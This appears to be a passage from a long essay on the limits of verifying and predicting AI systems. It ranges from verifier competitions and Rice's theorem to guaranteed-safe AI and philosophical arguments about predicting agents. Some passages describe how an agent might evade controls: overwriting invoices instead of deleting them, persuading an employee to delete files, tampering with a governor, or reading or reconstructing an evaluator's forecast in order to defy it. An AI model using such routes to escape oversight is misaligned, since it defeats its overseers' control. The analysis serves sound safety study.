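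Training can make a network easier to verify, though this often has drawbacks. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network trained for this purpose labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the test images, a verifier could prove that the label was correct and would stay correct if the image changed slightly. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3 per cent, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the images, up from 6.6 per cent.

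The closest the competition comes to a chatbot is a classifier with about 4,000 weights. One version decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns the user's sentence into numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. The researchers collect many rewordings of a question, treat each one's 30 numbers as a point in 30-dimensional space, and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording they did not collect may fall outside the box.

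Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 competing verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The runner-up gave none, although an AI system, Claude Code, had written it in about two months under the direction of the verifier's developers. If a verifier produced a proof that a simpler program could check, users would not have to trust the verifier's author. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

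Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so a property proved with very little margin can fail on a real machine. Some verifiers account for rounding errors.

### Rice's theorem

Better verifiers can extend these results, but what they can do for programs in general is limited. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. A behavioural property concerns which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not how its code is written.

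To see why, suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether any given program would delete the invoices folder. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I in a sealed area, where T cannot touch the folder, and then deletes the folder. The new program deletes the folder if T eventually stops, but not if T runs forever. We could therefore use the checker on the new program to find out whether T stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

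The theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes, is always right and works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints "hello" never deletes a folder. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A developer can use such a checker by running only the programs it approves. This will exclude some safe programs, but the developer needs only one that is both useful and provably safe.

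### How far the theorem applies to AI

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, restates Rice's theorem for agents. He treats an agent as a rule for choosing each action based on its history of perceptions and actions, and a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories. He shows that no automated procedure can decide, for every agent, whether its history will always stay in that set.

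Jilk says that this does not exclude a manual proof about one agent, and notes that an agent that never acts is easy to prove safe. He worries about how much work proofs for useful agents would take. Developers would have to redo the proof every time they changed the code, and if the agent learns, the proof must also cover everything it could learn from any experience. Chip designers can manage such proofs partly because they know from the start what a processor should do, whereas developers of general intelligence change their designs and aims as they go.

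In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that containing a superintelligence is impossible, because nobody can compute whether it will cause harm. They assume that it could run any program on any input, and their proof uses the construction above with "harm humans" in place of "delete the folder".

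This conclusion depends on the paper's definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop the machine when it is going to do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks every harmful act but also many harmless ones does not count, though most people would want one. The proof also assumes that the machine has an operation that harms people and can use it after running any program. A system that can run every program in a sealed area might still have no way to reach the invoices.

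Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for restricted programs, and that those restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but Rice's theorem does not prove this claim about usefulness.

One of their own examples shows that individual cases can sometimes be proved even when no procedure works for all of them. A *busy beaver* is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple computer. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2016, nobody had yet proved whether about 40 of the five-state programs ever stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state size with a computer-checked proof.

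### Finite systems and systems that change

Verifying a single language model with fixed weights and a maximum input length is difficult because of the number of possible prompts. Rice's theorem does not rule it out, since such a model is a finite object.

Language models also have a problem that image classifiers don't. The last step of their calculation usually gives every token a probability above zero, apart from rounding. If software draws tokens at random from the full list, the model can in principle produce any text, including a command to delete the invoices. A guarantee that the system will never issue that command is then false. To make it true, developers have to exclude improbable tokens, always choose the most probable one, or check the text before anything acts on it.

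If an agent can write notes to external memory and read them back without limit, however, no exhaustive check could finish even in principle, because the agent may never stop and the number of possible situations has no upper bound. Real storage is finite, but a one-terabyte disk has about 2 to the power of eight trillion possible states, too many to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes its properties decidable again, although checking them may still take too long.

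Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard language for describing objects and the relations between them. According to the theorem, no procedure can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof represents a program's run as a grid of time steps and memory cells. The complete grid is finite only if the program stops, so a procedure for listing these statements would solve Turing's problem.

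Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, but he accepts that certification is possible in principle for any one fixed finite structure. A company usually needs a guarantee only for machines up to some known size. There are finitely many of those, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita's other objection, that checking even a single finite system can take an impossible amount of computation, is more relevant in practice.

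He also applies Rice's theorem to the changes a system makes when it rewrites itself. He proves that no procedure can decide for every such system whether its next version will keep a safety property. He infers from this that a system can have a lasting certificate only if its behaviour eventually stops changing.

A small example shows that this inference is mistaken. Call a program safe if it gives an answer when its input is 0. Suppose each rewrite produces a program that gives, for input y, the answer the old one gave for y + 1. This makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that answers only when its input is 0. If we start with the program that returns its input unchanged, the next version returns y + 1, the one after that y + 2, and so on. The behaviour changes with every rewrite, but every version answers every input, which proves that they are all safe. The example meets the conditions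 of his theorem, which rules out a method that works for all self-modifying systems but not a proof for a particular one.

### Building systems that come with a proof

Melo and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that developers should build systems for which a proof is available, instead of building a system first and then trying to verify it. They propose starting with a few parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary network finishes its calculation in a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too.

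Some properties hold for each component but not for the combined system. For example, one component might be able to read customers' invoices but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read invoices. Neither can leak an invoice by itself, but together they can. So developers also need a proof about how the components interact.

A simpler design proves the behaviour of a filter on the model's outputs instead of the model itself. Melo and colleagues describe a *judge* that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Jilk had proposed a similar device for agents, a "deontological governor", which compares each proposed action with a set of rules and substitutes a permitted action if necessary. Developers could verify the governor once and keep it as the agent learns or its code changes, provided the agent cannot tamper with or bypass it.

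The company with the shared drive could do this now by changing the drive's software to carry out a delete command only if the command includes an approval code that a manager issued for that file. A proof about a few hundred lines of ordinary software would then establish, without anyone having to verify the language model, that the agent cannot use the delete command without such a code, whatever message arrives and whatever the model's weights are.

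But the agent could overwrite an invoice with a blank file, which destroys the contents without deleting the file. If the company adds a rule against that, the agent might email an employee and persuade them to delete the folder. Each rule is precise enough to prove that the agent follows it, but none captures everything the managers meant by "keep our invoices safe".

Stricter rules also block useful work. Gumbau Mezquita discusses *proof-carrying code*, where a system must supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it. This is attractive because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the system cannot take any safe action whose proof is too long or too hard to find.

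### Specifications and models of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components: a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model. With a world model, a proof can cover the results of an action as well as the command the system issues. If the world model involves chance, the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

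Small versions of this design already exist. In some of the control problems from the 2026 competition, the verifier receives a controller, equations for how the machine moves, and a set of safe states. It has to show that a machine starting in that set will never leave it. The controllers in these problems handle at most six numbers describing the machine's state. An agent that answers email would need a specification of acceptable business conduct and a world model that includes how customers and employees respond to messages, and nobody has written either.

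The competition also shows how a world model can limit a proof. In one set of problems, the verifier has to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. To keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers replaced the equations for the drone's flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore shows that the controller stabilises the approximation. It does not show that the controller stabilises a real drone, because that depends on how closely the approximation matches the drone's flight, including in conditions that nobody measured. If the researchers could prove a limit on the approximation's error, the proof could account for it, but any such limit for a real drone would rest on measurements.

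Jilk argues that this problem rules out guarantees about outcomes in the physical world. He wants people to stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure" about the safety of general AI, because neither we nor the agent can reliably predict what its actions will lead to. That goes too far for guarantees with a stated scope. Engineers can prove that an aircraft's network never gives a particular piece of advice within a specified range of conditions, and that proof is useful even though the sensors may fail. But he is right that the word "guarantee" misleads people when they take a proof about a model to be a claim about the world.

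Even a perfect world model would not solve the problem of writing the specification. Jilk assumes for the sake of argument that people agree on which consequences are desirable, but calls reaching such agreement extremely difficult. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty with their filter. "Harm", like "permission" in the guarantee about deleting files, needs a precise definition, and people would have to accept how that definition applies in situations they have never considered.

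Even a clear moral standard may be impossible to turn into a workable rule. Jilk's example is an agent that writes other agents. A rule that lets it create only successors that will always behave acceptably would require the governor to decide whether any given program will do so, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The governor could instead require every successor to use the same governor or to come with a proof, but either rule is stricter than the original standard and would forbid some successors that would always have behaved acceptably.

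## Is there a deeper reason why no finite mind could foresee another's acts?

The obstacles so far have mostly come from having too few tests, too little computing power, or no exact statement of what to prove. Theologians and philosophers have also argued that one finite mind could not foresee another's acts even if these obstacles were removed. Some of their arguments depend on free will, but others apply equally to machines, and several of those establish real limits. No predictor can be right about every possible agent, some agents can falsify any prediction they hear, and two agents cannot always both predict each other. But none of these limits prevents a larger finite mind from predicting a smaller deterministic one if it keeps the prediction secret.

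### Angels and the secrets of the heart

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked what angels can know. In his theology, angels are created minds without bodies, so they are finite but far more capable than people. Question 57 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae* describes two ways of knowing a future event. One is through its causes. If the causes make the event necessary, as with tomorrow's sunrise, a created mind can be certain of it. If they only usually produce it, the mind has to make an informed guess, as a doctor does about a patient's recovery. Angels guess better than doctors because they understand causes better, but neither can foresee chance events.

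The other way to know a future event is to see the event itself. Only God can do this, because God's eternity takes in all of time at once. A future event does not yet exist for an angel, so an angel cannot see it.

Aquinas treats secret thoughts similarly. An angel can infer them from their effects, as a doctor can detect some emotions from the pulse. But only God knows what is in a person's will, because only God can act on it directly. Even an angel that sees every concept in another angel's mind can't tell which one the other is using, because that depends on the other's will.

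Aquinas does not apply this denial to everything that acts. He says that angels can know what an animal wants, because an animal does not control its appetite, which follows from other causes. He also says that whatever follows necessarily from its causes can be known with certainty. If a program's output follows necessarily from its instructions and input, nothing in his argument rules out a created mind foreseeing it.

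In Disputation 52 of his *Concordia* (1588), the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to explain how God knows free acts through *middle knowledge*, which is knowledge of what each person would freely do in any circumstances, including those that never arise. Pohle and Preuss explain in *Scientia Media and the Medium of Divine Knowledge* that God has this knowledge before deciding what to create, and that it depends on what the creature would freely choose, not on God's power. Molina thought that completely understanding a person's will would not be enough for middle knowledge of their acts; the knower's intellect would also have to surpass that will infinitely. An angel surpasses a human being only finitely, so in his view it could not have middle knowledge of human acts.

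Molina needed this requirement because he defined a free agent as one that can still either act or not act when everything required for acting is in place. A complete description of the agent and its circumstances then leaves both outcomes open, so nobody can deduce the act from it. Making the knower infinitely superior does not explain how it could know the act anyway. The followers of the Dominican theologian Domingo Báñez rejected middle knowledge and held that God knows free acts through his own decree, which determines them. If an agent's acts do follow from its state and circumstances, Molina's reason for requiring an infinite intellect no longer applies.

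### Calculating conduct like an eclipse

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician and astronomer, thought that all acts follow from earlier causes. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), he wrote that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing, and could do the necessary calculations. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it, but he added that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from it.

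Laplace therefore also thought complete foresight was beyond human minds, but only because there is too much to know and calculate. Predicting one thing takes far less knowledge and calculation. He gives the example of Halley's comet, which has an orbit of about 76 years. Without knowing the position of every atom, Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet's path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. It did so in the middle of March, within a few weeks of his prediction.

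Immanuel Kant applied the idea to people in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He wrote that if we knew all of someone's motives, even the smallest, and every outside event that could influence them, we could calculate their future conduct as certainly as an eclipse. He maintained that the person would still be free, even though their conduct was predictable. In his view, acts are events in time and follow necessarily from earlier events, while freedom belongs to the person as a "thing in itself", which is not in time. He did not claim that anyone has such complete insight, which leaves open whether a finite mind could have it.

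### An agent that does the opposite

Some arguments against foresight do not depend on free will. One involves a machine with a button and a slot for a card. If someone inserts a card that reads "you will press the button", the machine does not press it. If the card reads "you will not press the button", or if there is no card, the machine presses it.

This machine is deterministic and very simple, yet neither card can be right. The predictions fail only because they are fed into the machine. An observer who sees the first card go in can write "it will not press" on paper, keep it out of the machine, and be right every time.

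The example shows that no one can correctly tell an agent whether it will do something if the agent always does the opposite of what it hears. It does not rule out a prediction that is kept secret, or one announced to an agent that has no wish to defy it, as when most people are told they will go to work tomorrow.

### Announcements that come true anyway

People often react to forecasts without trying to defy them. Farmers who hear that wheat will be expensive may plant more of it, which lowers the price. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct in such cases. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a forecast that will be true after they react to it.

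Suppose a city has two bridges, and the radio announces what share p of drivers will use the old one. Drivers want to avoid queues, so the share that actually uses it is 0.8 − 0.6p. If the radio announces 70 per cent, only 38 per cent of drivers use the old bridge, but if it announces 50 per cent, exactly 50 per cent do.

Such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in what people do. Let R(p) be the share that results from announcing p. R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0, because a share cannot be negative, and at most zero when p = 1, because a share cannot exceed 1. Since R(p) − p is continuous, it must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. At that p, R(p) = p, so the forecast is correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's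 fixed-point theorem.

This theorem does not apply to the machine with the cards because its reaction jumps between pressing and not pressing. A forecaster can avoid the jump with some agents by announcing a probability. If an agent presses with probability 1 − p whenever it hears the forecast p, a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. But no forecast is right for an agent that always presses when the forecast is 50 per cent or less and never presses when it is more.

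The theorem also gives no method for finding a correct forecast, and there may be more than one. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money, but a forecast that the bank will survive might also come true. A forecaster who can choose between two correct forecasts partly decides what happens.

### Whether the agent should believe the prediction

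In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, asked what a prediction means for the person it concerns. He assumed for the sake of argument that a person's brain fully determines their choices. Suppose scientists have a complete description of your brain and deduce, without telling you, that you will choose tea. Beliefs depend on the state of the brain, so if you came to believe their description, your brain would change and the description would be out of date.

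The scientists might adjust the description to be accurate if you believed it. But then it would be inaccurate if you did not, so you would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that, before you choose, no complete description of your brain and choice is both right for you to accept and wrong for you to reject. He thought this made the choice undetermined from your point of view, though an outside observer could still predict it.

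MacKay's argument restricts what an agent can consistently learn about the details of its own brain, but it restricts predictions of the agent's choice only when believing them could change that choice. If you like tea so much that you will choose it whether or not you believe the prediction "you will choose tea", then you would be right to accept that prediction and wrong to reject it.

### An agent that works out the prediction for itself

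The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that keeping a prediction secret may not stop the agent from learning it. He begins with predictions that the predictor's actions reveal. When an insurer refuses to cover a driver, the driver can infer that it expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. A clever enough agent might not even need a hint, because it could repeat the predictor's calculation.

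In his proof, a predictor tries to infer from some body of information which of several options an agent will choose. Scriven makes these assumptions about the agent:

- it chooses rationally among at least two options, and is able to take any of them;
- it cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options;
- it knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything that information implies about its choice before it has to choose.

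Suppose the information implies that the agent will choose option A. The agent works this out and chooses something else, so the prediction is false. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction. A predictor who expects this and reverses the prediction gains nothing, because the agent works out the final prediction, including any reversals, and again chooses something else.

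Scriven accepts that the predictor can succeed if the agent is wrong about what the predictor knows. He also notes that an agent with n options can prove at most n − 1 different predictions wrong. If one person predicts "yes" and another predicts "no", one of them will be right, though neither had good reason to be confident.

He claims that the agent can defeat statistical predictions just as easily. If the predictor concludes that the agent will choose from a certain half of the options r per cent of the time, the agent can choose from that half 100 − r per cent of the time. This rule fails when r is 50, because the agent then does what the predictor expected. The agent would need a rule with a jump, as with the button.

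Lewis and Richardson raised the more serious objection in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They point out that the predictor's failure is only interesting if the predictor had enough computing power to finish the prediction, and that the agent must also have enough to finish copying it. But how much each needs depends on how much the other has. Scriven took for granted that both could have enough at once, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

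Suppose a predictor and an agent can each predict the other only by simulating it step by step, which takes more steps than the other can do. If the predictor can do a million steps before the deadline and the agent can do a thousand, the predictor finishes its simulation, the agent runs out of time before it discovers the prediction, and the prediction is right. If the numbers are swapped, the agent can discover the prediction and act differently. Since they cannot both have more steps than the other, at most one of them can predict the other.

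For every agent there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict it, and for every predictor there could be an agent powerful enough to escape it. Scriven's conclusion that some agent could escape every predictor is tempting because it resembles these statements, but it does not follow from them. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but none is larger than all the others.

One could try to rescue Scriven's conclusion by imagining an agent that delays its choice until it has calculated as much as it needs. Lewis and Richardson reply that if such an agent is possible, so is a predictor that can calculate for as long as it needs. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, neither would ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. In any case, a finite agent with a deadline cannot delay its choice in this way.

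What remains of Scriven's argument rules out a correct prediction based on information and calculations that a determined agent can duplicate in time. A predictor can avoid this limit by having information the agent lacks or much more computing power than the agent.

### Predicting oneself

Karl Popper argued in 1950, in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, that prediction has limits even in a world that obeys classical physics. He considered a machine that is part of that world and predicts its own future. According to Takács, who traces the later debate to this article, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms and rules is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and checkable by a machine, it leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved.

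Popper also compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write down the first day of his life and so falls further and further behind. When a machine records its own state, the recording changes that state, so the record is always slightly out of date.

A machine can contain a full description of its own program. For example, programmers have written many short programs that print their own code. But if a program runs that description to predict its own behaviour, it has to simulate a program that is simulating itself, and so on without end, so it never reaches an answer.

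A shortcut sometimes avoids this problem. For example, a program that always prints "yes" can correctly print "yes" when someone asks what it will print. Popper's argument therefore rules out complete self-prediction but allows many partial predictions. It gives no reason why a second machine could not predict the first.

### No program predicts every program

Computer science has an exact version of this limit. Suppose there is a program P that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly predicts whether that program outputs "yes" on that input.

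We can then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses P to predict whether that program would answer "yes" when given its own text as input. D then gives the opposite answer.

When D is given its own text, it answers "no" if P predicts that it will answer "yes", and "yes" if P predicts that it won't. P is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. This is a *diagonal argument*, the method behind Turing's proof about stopping programs. Rice's theorem follows from that proof.

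The argument rules out a universal predictor, but it does not produce a program that nobody can predict. For each predictor P, it constructs a different program D that P fails to predict. If P always finishes, anyone can still predict D by running P on D and reversing its prediction.

Perfect prediction is possible for programs with a limited running time. For example, a predictor can be right about every program that finishes within a million steps by running each one to the end. This takes the predictor somewhat more than a million steps, because simulating a step takes more work than performing it. A version of D that consults this predictor would therefore also need more than a million steps, so it is not one of the programs the predictor has to be right about.

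But suppose the predictor always finishes within 900,000 steps. D then needs only a few more steps than that, so it does belong to the group, and the predictor gets it wrong. To be right about every program up to a given size and running time, a predictor needs more resources than the programs have. With fewer resources, it may still be right about a particular program, such as one that spends a million steps counting and then always answers "yes".

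### Limits on physical predictors

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends this kind of argument from programs to any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers. It starts with the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* has a setup, which includes the question it is asked, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does it have this value?" in every history that includes that setup.

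Wolpert proves that for every device there is something it cannot infer. The simplest case is its own conclusion, because to infer that, the device would have to correctly answer the question "will your answer be no?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong, because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it should have said "yes", because its answer was "no".

Extra computing power does not help, and neither does putting the correct answer to the difficult question into the device's setup. The theorem does not rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong even about a deterministic universe. The theorem covers only predictors that are part of the universe they predict, and Laplace did not say whether his intelligence was.

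A second theorem concerns two devices that can be set up independently, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Two such devices cannot both infer each other. Suppose device A must answer "will B say yes?" and device B must answer "will A say no?". A is right only if it gives the same answer as B, and B is right only if it gives the opposite answer to A, so they cannot both be right.

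This rules out mutual prediction, but one of the devices may still be able to infer the other. Wolpert proves that, under a mild condition, for every device there is another possible device that can set it up in any chosen way and correctly predict what it will conclude. However, a device in his theory is only a pair of functions, so the proof does not show that anyone could build the second device.

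### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Wolpert's second theorem concerns guaranteed correctness. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some simple games, two agents cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, however long they watch each other and whatever learning method they use.

Their example is a version of matching pennies. Each day, A and B each show heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A an ice cream cone for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. If they don't match, A buys B a coke if A showed heads or a bag of chips if A showed tails. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

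Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is due next. A expects tails and so plays tails. But if B is also good at predicting, B expects A to play tails and so plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. If each player is certain to play a particular side, their predictions cannot both be right.

The only way out is for at least one of them to choose at random. The other could then correctly predict the probabilities, but not the outcome. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both options have the same expected value. Suppose B values the coke at 3 and the chips at 2, and buying A a treat is worth −1 to B. If B thinks A will play heads with probability h, B's expected value is −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h for playing heads and 3h − (1 − h) = 4h − 1 for playing tails. These are equal only if h is exactly 3/7. If B estimates h at 0.4, heads is worth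 0.8 and tails 0.6, so B plays heads for certain.

There is no reason for B's estimate to be exactly 3/7. It depends on B's starting beliefs and the coins so far, so only finitely many estimates are possible on any given day. B's tastes could have any values in a continuous range, so the probability that they exactly fit one of those estimates is zero.

This version assumes that the players think only about the current day, but Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. In the published version, they conclude that the predicted probability of some action in such games is substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

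The theorem applies to players who know only each other's past actions, so it does not cover a player who also knows the other's tastes and way of thinking. The theorem also requires perfect rationality, because a player willing to accept a tiny loss could randomise between two options even when one was slightly better.

This result does not apply to someone who only watches. Foster and Young point out that an observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour. For example, if each player assumes that the other will play heads as often as in the past and responds accordingly, the long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies settle at the game's equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other. An outsider may therefore be able to predict how often an act occurs, even when the players cannot predict each single act.

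### A larger mind that keeps its prediction secret

None of these results rules out predicting a deterministic agent when the predictor knows the agent's complete state, the rules by which that state changes, and every input the agent will receive. The predictor can then simulate the agent step by step to find out what it will do. It needs to track only the agent's actual state, not every possible one. An agent with a thousand bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but the predictor can store the current state in a thousand bits, plus some working space.

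The predictor also has to finish before the agent acts, so it must be faster than the agent or able to make the agent wait. Its prediction must not change the agent's input. With the button machine, the predictor runs a copy with an empty slot, sees the copy press the button, and does not tell the machine its prediction.

People cannot meet these conditions for one another, because nobody can read or copy the complete state of a brain. An evaluator with a language model's weights comes much closer, because they can run an exact copy and hold back the original until the copy has finished. None of the arguments above shows that this method must fail, even if the model is much more capable than the evaluator.

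The arguments matter once the agent can find out what the evaluator predicted. Suppose the managers of the company with the shared drive save their forecast of the agent's behaviour on that drive. The agent may read the forecast, so the managers have to include it in the copy's input. If the agent reacts to forecasts by doing the opposite, no forecast they save there will be right. They can avoid this problem by storing the forecast where the agent can't read it.

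An agent could also try to reconstruct the forecast from the evaluator's software, as Scriven's agent does. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against a simple safety check similarly relied on the idea that an intelligent system could run the check on itself. By Lewis and Richardson's reasoning, the agent can defeat the forecast this way only if it has the software, knows what information the evaluator used, and can finish the calculation before it acts. The evaluator can prevent this by using far more computing power than the agent has.

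When two companies' agents negotiate, each may try to predict the other's next offer, and in general they cannot both succeed. An evaluator with copies of both agents is in a better position because it takes no part in the negotiation. If the agents receive no outside input, the evaluator can run the copies against each other and see how the negotiation goes.

### What chance and free will would add

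If some events are truly random, even complete knowledge of an agent and its surroundings gives only probabilities. Scriven notes that someone who wants to be unpredictable can base a choice on a quantum process. With n equally likely options, a predictor will be right one time in n. The predictor cannot be certain of any single act, although this success rate is perfectly predictable.

The random draws in a language model's output usually do not raise this problem, because most software uses a *pseudorandom* generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number. An evaluator who knows that number can reproduce the draws. If a company used a quantum source instead, the evaluator would have to record its draws or feed the same ones to both the original and the copy.

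In philosophy, *libertarian* freedom means that a person could have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If people have this kind of freedom, their past does not settle what they will do, so nobody can deduce a free act from it with certainty. Good guesses are still possible, since free people have habits and reasons.

This would support Aquinas's conclusion about the human will, but it has little to do with finite minds. An infinitely powerful calculator that worked from causes would also fail, because the causes would not contain the information it needed. That is why Aquinas described God as seeing the act itself rather than calculating the future.

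An act could also be fixed in advance even though no finite mind can get the information needed to predict it. If a person's choice depended on the exact quantum state of their brain, a predictor could not copy that state, because under quantum mechanics no one can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. Nobody has shown that human choices depend on such fine details. The behaviour of a program on an ordinary digital computer does not, apart from hardware faults, because engineers design the machine so that its stored bits can be read and copied exactly.
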